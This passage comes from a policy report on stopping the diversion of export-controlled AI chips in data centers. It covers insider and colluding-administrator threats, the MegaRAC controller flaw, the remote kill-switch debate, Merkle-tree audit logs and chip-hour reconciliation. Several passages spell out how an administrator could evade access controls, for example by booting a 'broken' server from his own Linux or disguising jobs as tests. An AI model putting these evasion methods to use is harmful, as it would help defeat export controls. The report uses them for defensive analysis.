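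NIST also warns about two-person rules where safety depends on an immediate response. Someone shutting down overheating servers should not have to wait for a second person's approval. Exempting shutdowns would do little to weaken export controls, because shutting servers down gives no one computing power.

### Thieves, insiders and colluding approvers

PAM works differently against an outsider with an administrator's login, an administrator acting alone, and an administrator whose approver is in on the scheme.

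| Step | Thief with an administrator's login | Administrator acting alone | Administrator and approver together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops most phishing | No effect | No effect |
| Second approval | Stops it if the approver checks | Stops it if the approver checks | No effect |
| Hidden credentials | Leaves nothing to copy | Leaves nothing to keep | Leaves nothing to keep |
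| Temporary rights | Limit time and scope | Limit time and scope | Limit little, since they can request more |
| Session recording | Records it under the wrong name | Records it | Records both names |
| Later review | May find it | May find it | Finds it only if the reviewer is independent |

An attacker is most dangerous after the administrator has logged in, for example if malware controls her laptop. He could then file requests in her name, but he would have to invent an order to justify them, and an approver who looked for the order would not find it. He would do better to wait for an approved session and use it for something else. Narrow rights would prevent this, but broad rights would let him create a hidden administrator account that remains after the session expires. Someone would have to watch the session recording to notice, so GSA recommends software that automatically searches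 for new privileged accounts.

A thief may bypass the privileged access management (PAM) system. Verizon's contributors mapped how permissions connect inside companies and found that in 16% of organizations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system. Verizon also found that, among breaches that did not begin with an employee's error or misuse, 31% started with a software vulnerability and 13% with credential abuse. PAM does little to stop an attacker who uses such a vulnerability to take direct control of a server.

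PAM also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen customer login, because it controls the operator's administrators, not the customer's engineers. But it limits the loss, because the thief can't exceed the customer's quota unless an administrator raises it, and that would take two people.

An administrator who wants to lend 64 idle H100s to a buyer would pass the identity checks, because his login is genuine. He cannot open an account for the buyer without a colleague's approval, so he would probably look for a task that needs no approval, such as the test jobs that operators routinely run on servers after repairs. He could run the buyer's work as a test on eight servers. The recording would show him starting it, but it would look like a normal part of his job.

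A time limit on tests would stop an administrator from running an unauthorized job as a test, or at least make him restart it often enough for somebody to notice. The operator could also compare power use with billing. Eight H100 servers at full load draw up to about 82 kilowatts, which is hard to explain if no customer is paying for them.

If the approver is part of the scheme, the approval step fails. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make this less likely. For example, if 20 people can approve requests and two are working together, a requester who can choose his approver will always choose his partner. If the system instead picks one of the other 19 at random, he gets his partner about 5% of the time, and every other attempt puts a false request in front of an honest colleague. If the two are on a night shift with only one other person, the chance rises to 50%. To reduce this risk, an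 operator could make requests for new customers wait until morning.

Selecting approvers at random does not help if honest approvers don't look closely. Even careful approvers may find nothing wrong, because an administrator working with a salesperson could attach a real contract from a shell company.

Evidence from fraud suggests that insiders cause larger losses when they collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) examined 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers and found that the median loss from schemes with three or more perpetrators was almost six times that from schemes with one. Part of the gap may arise because larger frauds can need more people. But one would also expect a gap if most controls are designed to stop one dishonest person acting alone.

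The median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by ordinary employees, according to ACFE. Privileged access management cannot stop a dishonest chief executive, who appoints the approvers and can order an administrator to process a contract that looks normal. The administrator would file a proper request, her colleague would properly approve it, and the recording would show nothing wrong.

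### How common insider misuse is

Insiders cause only a small share of known data breaches. Verizon classified 766 (3.4%) of the 22,625 confirmed breaches it collected between November 2024 and October 2025 as privilege misuse, meaning that someone abused legitimate access. The share was nearly 8% two years earlier, and Verizon attributes part of the drop to changes in which organizations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders.

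Convenience was a motive in 60% of the 766 cases, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%. Verizon knew the person's job in only 89 cases. Ordinary users accounted for 54% of those, and the rest included developers and system administrators.

These figures cover theft or exposure of data. Verizon would not count an administrator lending out servers as a breach if no data were disclosed. It recorded another 375 misuse incidents without a confirmed disclosure but does not report how many, if any, involved stolen computing time. The average company also has much less to offer a buyer than an operator with thousands of export-controlled chips, so the 3.4% is probably a poor guide to how tempting such access is.

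ACFE's data may be a better guide to how such a scheme would run, because lending out an employer's servers is a form of theft from the employer. The median case cost $104,000 and the average scheme lasted about 12 months before discovery, according to Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* (2026). At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $104,000 buys 52,000 chip-hours, or about six H100s for a year. Lending out 64 for a year would cost the operator about $1.1 million, which is far above the median but below the average loss in ACFE's cases.

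Checking people before hiring them catches few fraudsters. *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their pre-employment checks without a red flag. Some of them may have been honest when hired.

Some administrators are not who they claim to be. Verizon reports that North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs, often as programmers, while accomplices keep the company laptops at a local address. It estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities, typically three to five each, which suggests a few thousand workers. If an operator hired one as a remote administrator, every privileged access management (PAM) step would work as designed, but under a false name. GSA advises that privileged users most likely need the highest level of identity proofing.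 This level involves in-person enrollment, which would make such a hire much harder.

An insider may also act under pressure. One of Verizon's contributors examined nearly 270,000 work computers and found that about 1 in 500 employees had used theirs to view extremist, violent or exploitative material. A foreign intelligence service could use this to blackmail them.

Tips expose fraud more often than any other method. They uncovered 43% of ACFE's cases, according to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026), and ACFE found that just over half of tips came from employees. An operator could therefore gain more from giving its technicians a safe way to report a suspicious allotment than from recording more video. If the operator is involved in the fraud, technicians would need a way to reach BIS or the chip supplier.

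### Evidence that PAM works

The strongest numbers come from insurance data. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. It calculated a "signal strength" for each control by dividing the share of companies without the control that reported an event by the share of companies with it that did. If 6% of companies without a control and 2% of those with it reported an event, the signal strength would be 3.

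The PAM question scored 2.92, the second-highest result in the study. The top result, for software that enforces secure settings, may depend on a few companies, because it compared the 96% that had the software with the 4% that did not. The PAM result does not have this problem, since only 35% of companies had the control.

However, the question was whether a company managed administrator rights on desktops and local machines. Managing those rights mainly prevents an employee, or malware on an employee's computer, from installing software. The study did not test second approvals, hidden credentials or recorded sessions on servers.

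Marsh McLennan also looked at each control separately, although companies that adopt one tend to adopt others. Companies that manage desktop rights probably do many other things well, and those must account for some of the 2.92 score. The result for administrator logins shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. Requiring multifactor authentication (at least two proofs of identity) for administrators scored 0.85, which means that companies with the rule had slightly more events than companies without it. The rule surely did not cause the extra events. Perhaps larger companies, which face more attacks, were more likely to have it. Companies that required multifactor authentication for remote access, administrators and sensitive data together did better, with a score of 1.44.

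Guccione relies on weaker evidence. He writes that organizations adopting PAM and zero trust achieve "measurable security outcomes". He cites "recent global research" in which more than 53% report better protection of sensitive data and 47% report a stronger compliance posture. The 53% figure matches a survey by Keeper Security, the company he runs.

Frontier Enterprise's *Evolving attacks call for privileged access management, says report* describes Keeper's online survey of 4,000 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organizations with at least 250 employees. The survey ran from March 25 to April 11, 2025. Of respondents with a privileged access management product, 53% reported better protection of sensitive data, and 49% reported fewer incidents of privilege misuse.

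These are opinions about a product that the respondents' organizations had already bought and that many respondents had presumably recommended. Frontier Enterprise mentions no incident counts from before and after the purchase, and no comparison with similar companies that had not bought PAM. The 49% figure reflects leaders' beliefs about what happened to misuse, and an organization that does not detect misuse will also report little of it. A stronger compliance posture may just mean that the company can satisfy auditors more easily.

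Nobody in the survey reported on diverted chips or computing time, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country it covered. Guccione calls it an "evidence-based model" for deciding who may receive controlled technology, which is much more than the survey can support. It would be fairer to cite it as evidence that about half of PAM users think PAM helps them.

The same survey also shows that PAM can be difficult to install. Keeper Security's *Securing Privileged Access* reports that 53% of organizations with PAM struggle to connect it to their other security tools (a separate finding from the survey's better-known 53% figure). Staff also resist losing access they are used to, and 27% of respondents complained that leadership did not make PAM a priority, according to Enterprise Times' *Keeper Security survey shows PAM users see fewer security incidents* (2025). GSA expects that agencies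 may need several years to add all the capabilities. A license condition that required full PAM on delivery might therefore produce a system that is documented but mostly not in use.

An operator could measure its controls more directly by testing them. FedRAMP already requires penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. A tester could also use a real administrator's account to request chips for an invented customer or a change of recorded owner without supporting documents. If approvers who did not expect a test refused 45 of 50 requests, the operator could estimate that a lone insider had about a 10% chance of getting such a request approved.

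## Controlling remote management of servers and chips

A PAM system can approve and record only the connections that pass through it. A technician can control an AI server through its main operating system, its management controller, its firmware, the software that manages its AI chips, or the scheduler that assigns jobs. An administrator who wanted to secretly lend out a server would look for the route that the operator monitors least.

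### Five ways to control a server

The management controller has its own network connection, so an administrator in another country can use it to switch the server on or off, see its screen and install a different operating system. Operators depend on this because they would otherwise have to send someone to the rack each time a server hangs. The controller is outside the main operating system's control but has full access to the server's resources, according to the *July 2 Advisory* from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines.

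Firmware is low-level software stored on a server's components, including the main board, the controller, the AI chips and the network cards. It starts before the operating system and determines what the server loads next. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and the software that runs on it.

The host system is the server's main operating system, usually a version of Linux. An administrator with full rights there can run any program, read customers' files and stop the logging software.

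The AI chips need their own software. A driver passes work from the host to the chips. Fleet software collects temperature, load and error readings from thousands of chips, and can reset a chip, cap its power or install a new driver across the whole site. A scheduler decides which customer's job runs on which chips.

| Layer | What someone can do there | What the PAM system sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
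| Management controller | Restart the server or replace its operating system | Nothing, unless controller logins go through it |
| Firmware | Change how the server starts, or disable parts of it | Who started an update, but not what the new code does |
| Host system | Run programs, read data, stop the logs | Most of it, if all logins go through it |
| Driver and fleet software | Reset chips, limit their power, hide their readings | People's logins, but few of the software's own commands |
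| Scheduler | Give chips to a job or take them away | Changes to quotas, but not each job |

An administrator could secretly lend a buyer a server with eight H100s by reporting it as broken and using the management controller to start it from his own copy of Linux. This would avoid both the scheduler, which records jobs under an account, and the PAM system, which records administrators who log in to the host. His copy of Linux would also lack the operator's logging and fleet software, so the server would stop reporting, as a broken one would. The remaining evidence would be the controller's own event log, the network traffic and the readings from the rack's power meter.

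Losing control of one server matters little. But operators usually manage controllers in bulk, and someone who controls 95 of them controls 760 H100s, just over the threshold in the November rule.

### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

The software on management controllers can have serious flaws. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes one in MegaRAC, which AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. An attacker who could reach an affected controller over the network could take it over without a valid login, so strong passwords and security keys don't prevent the attack. Censys lists the flaw's severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

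The affected hardware includes AI servers. The Hacker News (2025) lists HPE's Cray XD670, which HPE sells with eight H100s, among the models confirmed to have the flaw. Eclypsium lists AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use the firmware.

AMI released a fix on March 11, 2025, but each server maker then had to build it into its own version of the firmware, and each operator had to install that version. HPE and Lenovo had released updates by the time of The Hacker News's report, which quoted Eclypsium's warning that patching requires taking machines offline. At $2 per chip-hour, an operator with 10,000 H100s would lose $20,000 for every hour that all of them were down. That is a modest sum, but a customer's training run may span hundreds of servers and stop when one of them restarts.

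By the time AMI issued its fix, researchers had found more than 1,000 servers with MegaRAC controllers exposed to the internet, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. The figure excludes controllers on internal networks, which an intruder could attack after breaking into the network another way.

On June 25, 2025, 106 days after AMI's fix, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Eclypsium says it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline for applying the makers' fixes or stopping use of the product. Some companies were still waiting for complete patches when CISA acted, according to Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated,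 CISA warns*.

The catalog entry lists a remedy and a deadline but no victims, so it is unclear whether attackers reached any AI cluster. The deadline binds only US federal civilian agencies, and the law firms' summaries of the November rule mention no equivalent deadline for a data center in Malaysia with thousands of controlled chips.

### Protecting the management layer

An operator can put the controllers on a separate network that neither the internet nor customers' machines can reach. This would have kept most outsiders away from a MegaRAC controller even before a patch arrived. FedRAMP has no control written for management controllers, but a general one in *System and Communications Protection*, for isolating security functions from everything else, comes close. Only Class D, the strictest of the three classes with their own lists of required controls, has to meet it. No class has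 to meet a tougher version that requires separate hardware.

Administrators still need access to the management network, so the operator can leave a single gateway that accepts connections only from the PAM system. Controller sessions then need the same approval and recording as other administrator work. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* requires providers in Classes C and D to route remote access through managed entry points and to allow privileged commands remotely only in a form that leaves evidence for an assessor. People can bypass the gateway if the network has another connection, such as a supplier's cellular modem or a cable left over from installation, so the operator has to keep looking for these.

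A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 standard servers, each with a password-protected controller. If the operator gives every controller the same password to save time, a thief who learns it can control every server on the site. The PAM system can set a different password for each controller and keep them in its vault, so that a stolen password gives control of only one server. FedRAMP requires providers to change default passwords before first use, and to change shared passwords when someone leaves the group that uses them.

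Signing protects firmware against tampering. The maker signs each release with a secret key, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key before accepting the firmware. When no signature is available, FedRAMP accepts other checks, such as comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) with a trusted copy. Both methods show only that nobody has altered the maker's release, so the flawed MegaRAC firmware would have passed because it was genuine.

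These measures protect the operator against thieves and dishonest staff, but an operator that wants to serve a restricted company can open a second gateway.

### Cutting off remote access

An operator that discovers an intruder or a forbidden customer has to cut off their access quickly. An older FedRAMP template for moderately sensitive systems required providers to be able to disconnect or disable remote access within 15 minutes. FedRAMP's current list still contains this control, but it lets the provider choose the time limit and does not require any class to meet the control.

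FedRAMP is also unlikely to bring one back. It announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that it would remove nearly all the values it had set for providers. It argued that fixed values push companies to build separate government versions of their services. It also argued that a minimum tends to become a maximum, because a provider that has to do something every 30 days will promise 30 days even if its commercial service does it daily. FedRAMP launched the final rules later that month in *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers with existing certifications generally have to adopt them at their first independent assessment completed after January 1, 2027.

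The argument about minimums makes sense for companies that want to be secure and write down only the least they can promise, but less sense for an operator that profits from restricted customers and would choose a long time limit. If BIS wanted operators to cut off access within a certain time, it would have to state the limit in the license, because citing FedRAMP would no longer set one.

During a 15-minute delay, an intruder could use only about 190 chip-hours of computing power on 758 H100s. Data theft is a bigger problem. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the intruder could copy about 1.1 terabytes in that time, enough for the weights of a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

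To cut off a person's access completely, the operator would need to end their PAM session, cancel their running jobs, end any controller sessions, change the passwords they may have seen and check whether they altered the firmware. The operator could time these steps in a drill, which would be more informative than a time limit in a policy document.

### Supplier support and when it is an export

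Operators give some outsiders access, such as the chip and server makers' engineers who diagnose faults remotely. A careful operator opens an account for one repair, limits it to the faulty machine, has an employee watch the session, and sets the account to expire when the repair should be done. FedRAMP requires Class C and D providers to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically, but lets them choose how soon. FedRAMP also requires providers to keep a list of authorized maintenance organizations and to supervise anyone who lacks the necessary authorization.

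Repairs also give people a legitimate reason to take chips out of the building. FedRAMP asks providers to document custody of their hardware, including replacement devices. For AI chips, the operator could check the serial number of each faulty part that leaves against the maker's record of receiving it.

A support session can break export rules even when the engineer does what the operator asked. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. Technology here means information, such as unpublished design documents or repair instructions. Someone can release it by sharing a screen, explaining it on a call or pasting it into a support ticket.

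Suppose a server fails in Malaysia and an engineer in California joins a video call to fix it. If she only restarts the server, she probably exports nothing. If she opens an unpublished diagnostic manual on the shared screen, she may be exporting it to Malaysia. If a Chinese citizen is also on the call, the engineer may be releasing it to China too, because under the EAR a release to a person generally counts as a release to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether she needs a license depends on how the rules classify the information, who receives it and what they will use it for.

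Encrypting the call does not solve this, because the technician reading the manual sees the decrypted text. The EAR exclude some transfers of encrypted technology, provided that the encryption is end-to-end and nobody deliberately stores the data in an arms-embargoed country. Friling Law notes that this exclusion does not authorize access to the decrypted text.

The EAR also restrict handing over passwords and keys. Anyone who shares a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release of technology or software needs the same kind of authorization as for the release itself. As Friling Law describes it, the rule covers information and software. It would probably not apply to an administrator who gives a restricted company a login only to run its own jobs, so BIS would have to rely on its rules on how the chips are used.

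Companies can face large penalties when foreign staff gain digital access to controlled data. Boeing agreed in February 2024 to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged violations of the separate US rules for weapons, according to Friling Law. The allegations included more than 100 downloads of controlled data from a company repository by foreign employees and contractors. The case involved stored documents rather than remote repairs, but a supplier's support staff often use similar repositories.

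FedRAMP tells providers to document any nationality requirements for maintenance staff, but a provider with none can comply by saying so. An operator with controlled chips would also need to find out each support engineer's location and citizenship before sharing any unpublished information with them.

### Whether anyone should be able to disable chips remotely

An operator can already turn off its own servers through their management controllers. The dispute is over whether to give the chip's maker or the US government that power, so that they could turn the servers off even if the operator refused.

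In May 2025 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required manufacturers to include tracking technology and left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Around the same time, a US lawmaker proposed location checks and restrictions on whether chips could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

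Chinese officials responded before Congress had passed anything. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its ban on H20 sales to China, according to Tang's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American AI experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". This is weak evidence of a backdoor in the H20, because Nvidia could have these technologies without having built them into the chip.

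Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then argued in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they should never have any. His main argument is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who stole the means to operate it could turn off every chip that had one. Good security, he says, uses several layers so that one mistake does not bring down the whole system. He adds that a flaw in the hardware would be permanent.

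Reber's precedent is the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project. The chip encrypted communications but let the government hold keys to decrypt them. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and Reber writes that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The comparison is a good warning about centrally held keys, but it is weaker in other respects because the Clipper chip threatened people's privacy, while a disabling switch need not reveal any data.

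His examples of Nvidia processors in CT scanners, casino machines and game consoles are also less relevant than they look, because a rule could cover only the data center chips that already need export licenses. Supercomputers and commercial AI services would still be at risk if someone misused the switch.

Chip makers already hold firmware signing keys, which a thief could use to produce a malicious update that servers would accept as genuine. But operators decide when to install updates, and can wait if something looks wrong. Reber similarly rejects comparisons between an export enforcement switch and "find my phone" or "remote wipe", because those are optional features under the user's control. An enforcement switch would have to be mandatory, since smugglers would opt out of an optional one.

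The best argument for a remote off switch is that it would not depend on the operator. Every other protection in this section does, so none would have stopped Company-1 from sending servers to China, as it allegedly did. A working switch could make chips worthless after they arrived, and buyers would pay less for chips that might stop at any time. It could also let BIS respond to a violation that it discovers too late to block the shipment.

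How well remote shutdown works would depend on its design. If chips run until they receive a command to stop, a smuggler can keep them offline so the command never arrives. If they need a new permit every 30 days, say, to keep running, disconnecting them doesn't help the smuggler. But an honest operator's chips would then also stop if the permit service failed for a month, or if Washington withheld permits in an unrelated trade dispute. Foreign governments would notice that risk, and the H20 summons suggests that even the suspicion of a remote off switch can cause trouble for American chip sales.

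Neither design would affect chips that smugglers have already moved into China, unless the owners installed new firmware that disabled their own chips. Someone would also have to decide which chips to turn off, and could choose wrongly. Nvidia could not account for roughly 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors. If the government had disabled them while they were in lawful use at a site Nvidia had not visited, the lost computing time would have been worth about $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Location checks built into the chips, which a later section covers, could reduce such mistakes.

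Congress seems to have moved away from requiring a remote shutdown switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42-0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, which cites Bloomberg, that version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a House committee's press release, describes location verification as a requirement. It also mentions a study of further safeguards, which could revive the idea of a shutdown switch.

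The act is now close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, described its goal as tagging exported chips to show which country they go to, though such a tag would not turn the chips off.

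Suppliers can make diverted chips less useful by refusing to support them, as Nvidia does, but this is a weaker measure. Without the makers' updates, a smuggled server may keep flaws like the one in MegaRAC, but its owner can still use it.

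## Keeping access logs that an outside party can trust

In a data center, the PAM system already records administrators' sessions, the scheduler records which jobs ran on which chips, and every management controller keeps its own event log. An export control officer would want to use these records to answer specific questions, such as how many chips restricted companies could use at one site on March 14. Ordinary security logs seldom help with that, because security teams design them to catch intruders. They record accounts and network addresses, but usually not who owns the customer or how many chips it had.

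The officer also needs a reason to believe the answer, since the people who run a log can usually edit it.

### What the log has to record

The Legal 500 lists questions that companies should ask under the November rule. They include who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the customer's parent has its headquarters, whether an intermediary is involved, and whether the use has changed since installation. A log can supply the facts for most of these if it has six kinds of entry:

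| Entry | What an auditor can work out from it |
| --- | --- |
| Account, and the enrolled person or program behind it | Who used the chips, as far as the operator knows |
| Verified owner, with the date and evidence of the check | Whether the use counts toward BIS's limits |
| Source: network address and device | Whether connections fit the customer's stated location |
| Chips allotted: model, number, serial numbers and site | How much TPP the customer had |
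| Start and end of each allotment | Which allotments overlapped |
| Administrator changes: old value, new value, who made the change and who approved it | Whether someone altered any of the other entries |

An auditor needs the history of the owner entry to tell whether the use has changed. If a Chinese company buys a customer on June 1, the customer's chips count from that day, so the log needs both the old owner and the new one. An ordinary customer database records only the current owner.

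The log should record every chip that a customer could use, including idle ones, because the threshold is based on access. It should also record the site, since BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest. This separation would make the log much easier to audit, because the auditor could count the chips in one pool and check that nobody moved more in.

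To apply BIS's older 50% test, the auditor needs records of all the chips at a site, including idle ones. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s. A restricted company rents 400, other customers rent 300, and 300 are idle. The restricted company rents 40% of the site's capacity but 57% of the chips in use. WilmerHale describes the test as a share of the data center's capacity, which suggests that 40% is the relevant figure, but an operator in this position would want to ask BIS.

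FedRAMP covers part of this list. It requires log records from at least every system and network component that can produce them. For systems that have to meet its control on non-repudiation, it also requires "irrefutable evidence" of who added, changed, deleted or approved data, which would cover edits to the owner field. It has providers flag which users are contractors or foreign nationals, but a user's citizenship does not show who owns the customer. Its catalog has no entry for the number of AI chips someone can use.

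None of the six entries requires the operator to look at a customer's code, data or model. Leaving these out makes customers more likely to accept the log, but then an auditor can't tell what the chips were computing.

### The five-year rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* of the EAR requires companies to keep records for five years after the export from the United States, any known later reexport, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. For example, a seller might ship chips in January 2027, and the operator might rent them to a licensed Chinese customer until December 2030. If the rental counts as part of the transaction, companies must keep the records until December 2035.

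The list of records to keep includes contracts, correspondence, financial records and notes, but does not mention access logs. It ends with a general category for other records "pertaining to" a covered transaction. When an operator starts giving restricted companies more computing power than the threshold allows, BIS treats this as a transfer, so the logs of that rental probably qualify. It is less clear whether an operator that believes all its customers are permitted must keep its logs. Such an operator would see no transaction to document, and could delete the logs that an investigator would later need to test that belief.

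It is also unclear whether a foreign operator has to keep any records. Part 762 applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part in a covered transaction, and to anyone in any country whom another part of the EAR requires to keep records. A Malaysian cloud company that bought its servers from a local dealer may fall into neither group. BIS could settle the matter by requiring the records in a license, because people abroad must hand over, free of charge, any records that a license requires them to keep.

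The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also amends Part 762. The seller's file on how a data center vets its customers is useful, but it would not include logs of what those customers did.

Older logs have also become more important because BIS now maintains that some rentals have needed a license since October 2023. A company that has rented chips to Chinese customers since then may need three years of allotment records to show that none of them used more than half of a site. If it thought the rentals were legal, it had little reason to keep such records. It can't delete any that BIS has requested, even informally, without written permission, including after the five-year retention period ends.

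The entries in the table are cheap to store. At 1,000 bytes per session, a million sessions a month add up to 60 gigabytes over five years. Video of administrators' screens takes far more space, so an operator might keep the typed commands for the full period and the video for a shorter time.

Part 762 also has a rule about tampering, but it applies only to companies that keep copies in place of original records. Their systems must record every change, who made it and when, and store this information so that nobody can alter it afterward. BIS lets each company choose how to do this.

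### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The usual method uses hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that operators can use to check firmware. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any data into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose an administrator edits entry 400,000 in a log of a million, changing a customer's owner from a Chinese company to a Singaporean one. That entry's hash changes, which changes the next entry's hash, and so on to the end of the log.

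An administrator who edits a hash-chained log can recompute the 600,000 later hashes in about a second, which makes the log consistent again. The edit can be detected only if someone outside his control kept a copy of the last hash from before he made it.

Checking a chain is also awkward. To confirm that entry 400,000 is genuine, an auditor has to see every entry after it, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the question. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. For a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

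root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, d, and H(a || b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a || b), and checks that the final value matches the root. The other three entries stay private.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

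The operator then signs the root, along with the time and the number of entries, and sends it to an outsider, for example every hour. Once the outsider has it, the operator can't change any of those entries without producing a different root. The signature keeps the operator from later denying that it sent this root. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order, with new ones added at the end.

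If roots go out hourly, an administrator still has up to an hour to alter an entry before the next root is sent. An operator could also keep two logs and send one set of roots to BIS and another to the chip supplier. The recipients would catch this by comparing roots, which they can do without seeing each other's data.

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, record the certificates they issue in public logs built on Merkle trees. Anyone who runs a website can search these logs for certificates they did not request. Chip rentals have no equivalent of the website owner, because a restricted company that benefits from a missing or false entry will not report it.

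### What a tamper-evident log misses

A signed root proves that nobody has altered the log since the outsider received the root, but not that the log was complete or true at that point. The administrator in the earlier example who started a "broken" server from his own copy of Linux would create no scheduler entry, so the log would be incomplete without anyone altering it. An operator that knowingly rents to a Chinese company could record the customer as Singaporean from the first day, and the Merkle tree would preserve that false entry like any other.

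Omissions are easier to detect if every server has to add log entries at regular intervals. If each server reports its load every minute, one that stops for three weeks leaves a gap that the operator has to explain. A dishonest operator could write a program that sends false reports, but measurements signed by the chip would make that harder.

Even false entries have some value if the operator can't revise them later. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared false records and staged replica servers when they expected inspections. An operator with hourly roots would have to make up false entries as events happened, before knowing what an inspector would ask, and keep them consistent with billing, power use and network traffic for years.

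### Looking for missing chip-hours

An auditor can test whether a log is complete by comparing it with the total computing time that the chips could have supplied. Take a site with 4,096 H100s over a 30-day month:

4,096 chips × 720 hours = 2,949,120 chip-hours

If the log accounts for 2,700,000 of these chip-hours through customer jobs, tests and recorded repairs, 249,120 remain unaccounted for, or 8.4% of the total. That is equivalent to 346 chips running full time for 720 hours. At 15,832 TPP each, those chips total about 5.5 million TPP, less than half of BIS's threshold.

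The monthly average could hide a larger breach, because the same number of missing chip-hours could come from more chips over a shorter time:

| Chips in use without a log entry | How long 249,120 chip-hours would last | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 346 | 30 days | 5.5 million |
| 758 | 13.7 days | 12.0 million |
| 4,096 | 2.5 days | 64.8 million |

The auditor should therefore compare the totals hour by hour. A steady gap of about 346 chips would rule out the lower rows of the table. The gap might still matter if the operator openly rents chips to restricted companies. If those companies rent 412 chips, which is legal without a license, and the unexplained 346 also serve a restricted company, the total is 758 and the site is over the threshold.

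Unexplained chips may be idle while they wait for a customer or a part, or somebody may have restarted them without filing a ticket. Power use helps to distinguish these cases. The 346 chips would fill about 43 servers, which together draw up to 440 kilowatts at full load and much less when idle. If their racks drew close to full power all month, somebody was using the chips.

This comparison works badly for small amounts. The administrator who lends out 64 chips for a month uses 46,080 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the site's total. Power use can vary by more than that as customers change their workloads. An auditor would probably need power readings for each rack to notice him, and would have to know which racks should be idle.

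The operator could also hide a gap by logging the missing hours under a real customer's name. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 249,120 chip-hours should bring in about $498,000. The auditor could look for the payment and ask a sample of customers whether the hours in the log match what they used. A customer with no part in the scheme would have no reason to confirm hours it never received.

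All of this depends on the declared count of 4,096 chips being correct. An operator that has 4,500 chips and declares 4,096 can keep the other 404 out of every calculation. The auditor needs an independent count, such as one from the supplier's delivery records or an inspection of serial numbers. The copied serial numbers reported in The Information's investigation suggest that checking stickers is not enough.

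A related FedRAMP control calls for analyzing audit records together with performance data, system monitoring or vulnerability scans to find unusual activity. It would give an assessor a reason to ask for the power readings, but not to ask whether the site's chip-hours are all accounted for.

### The false-alarm problem

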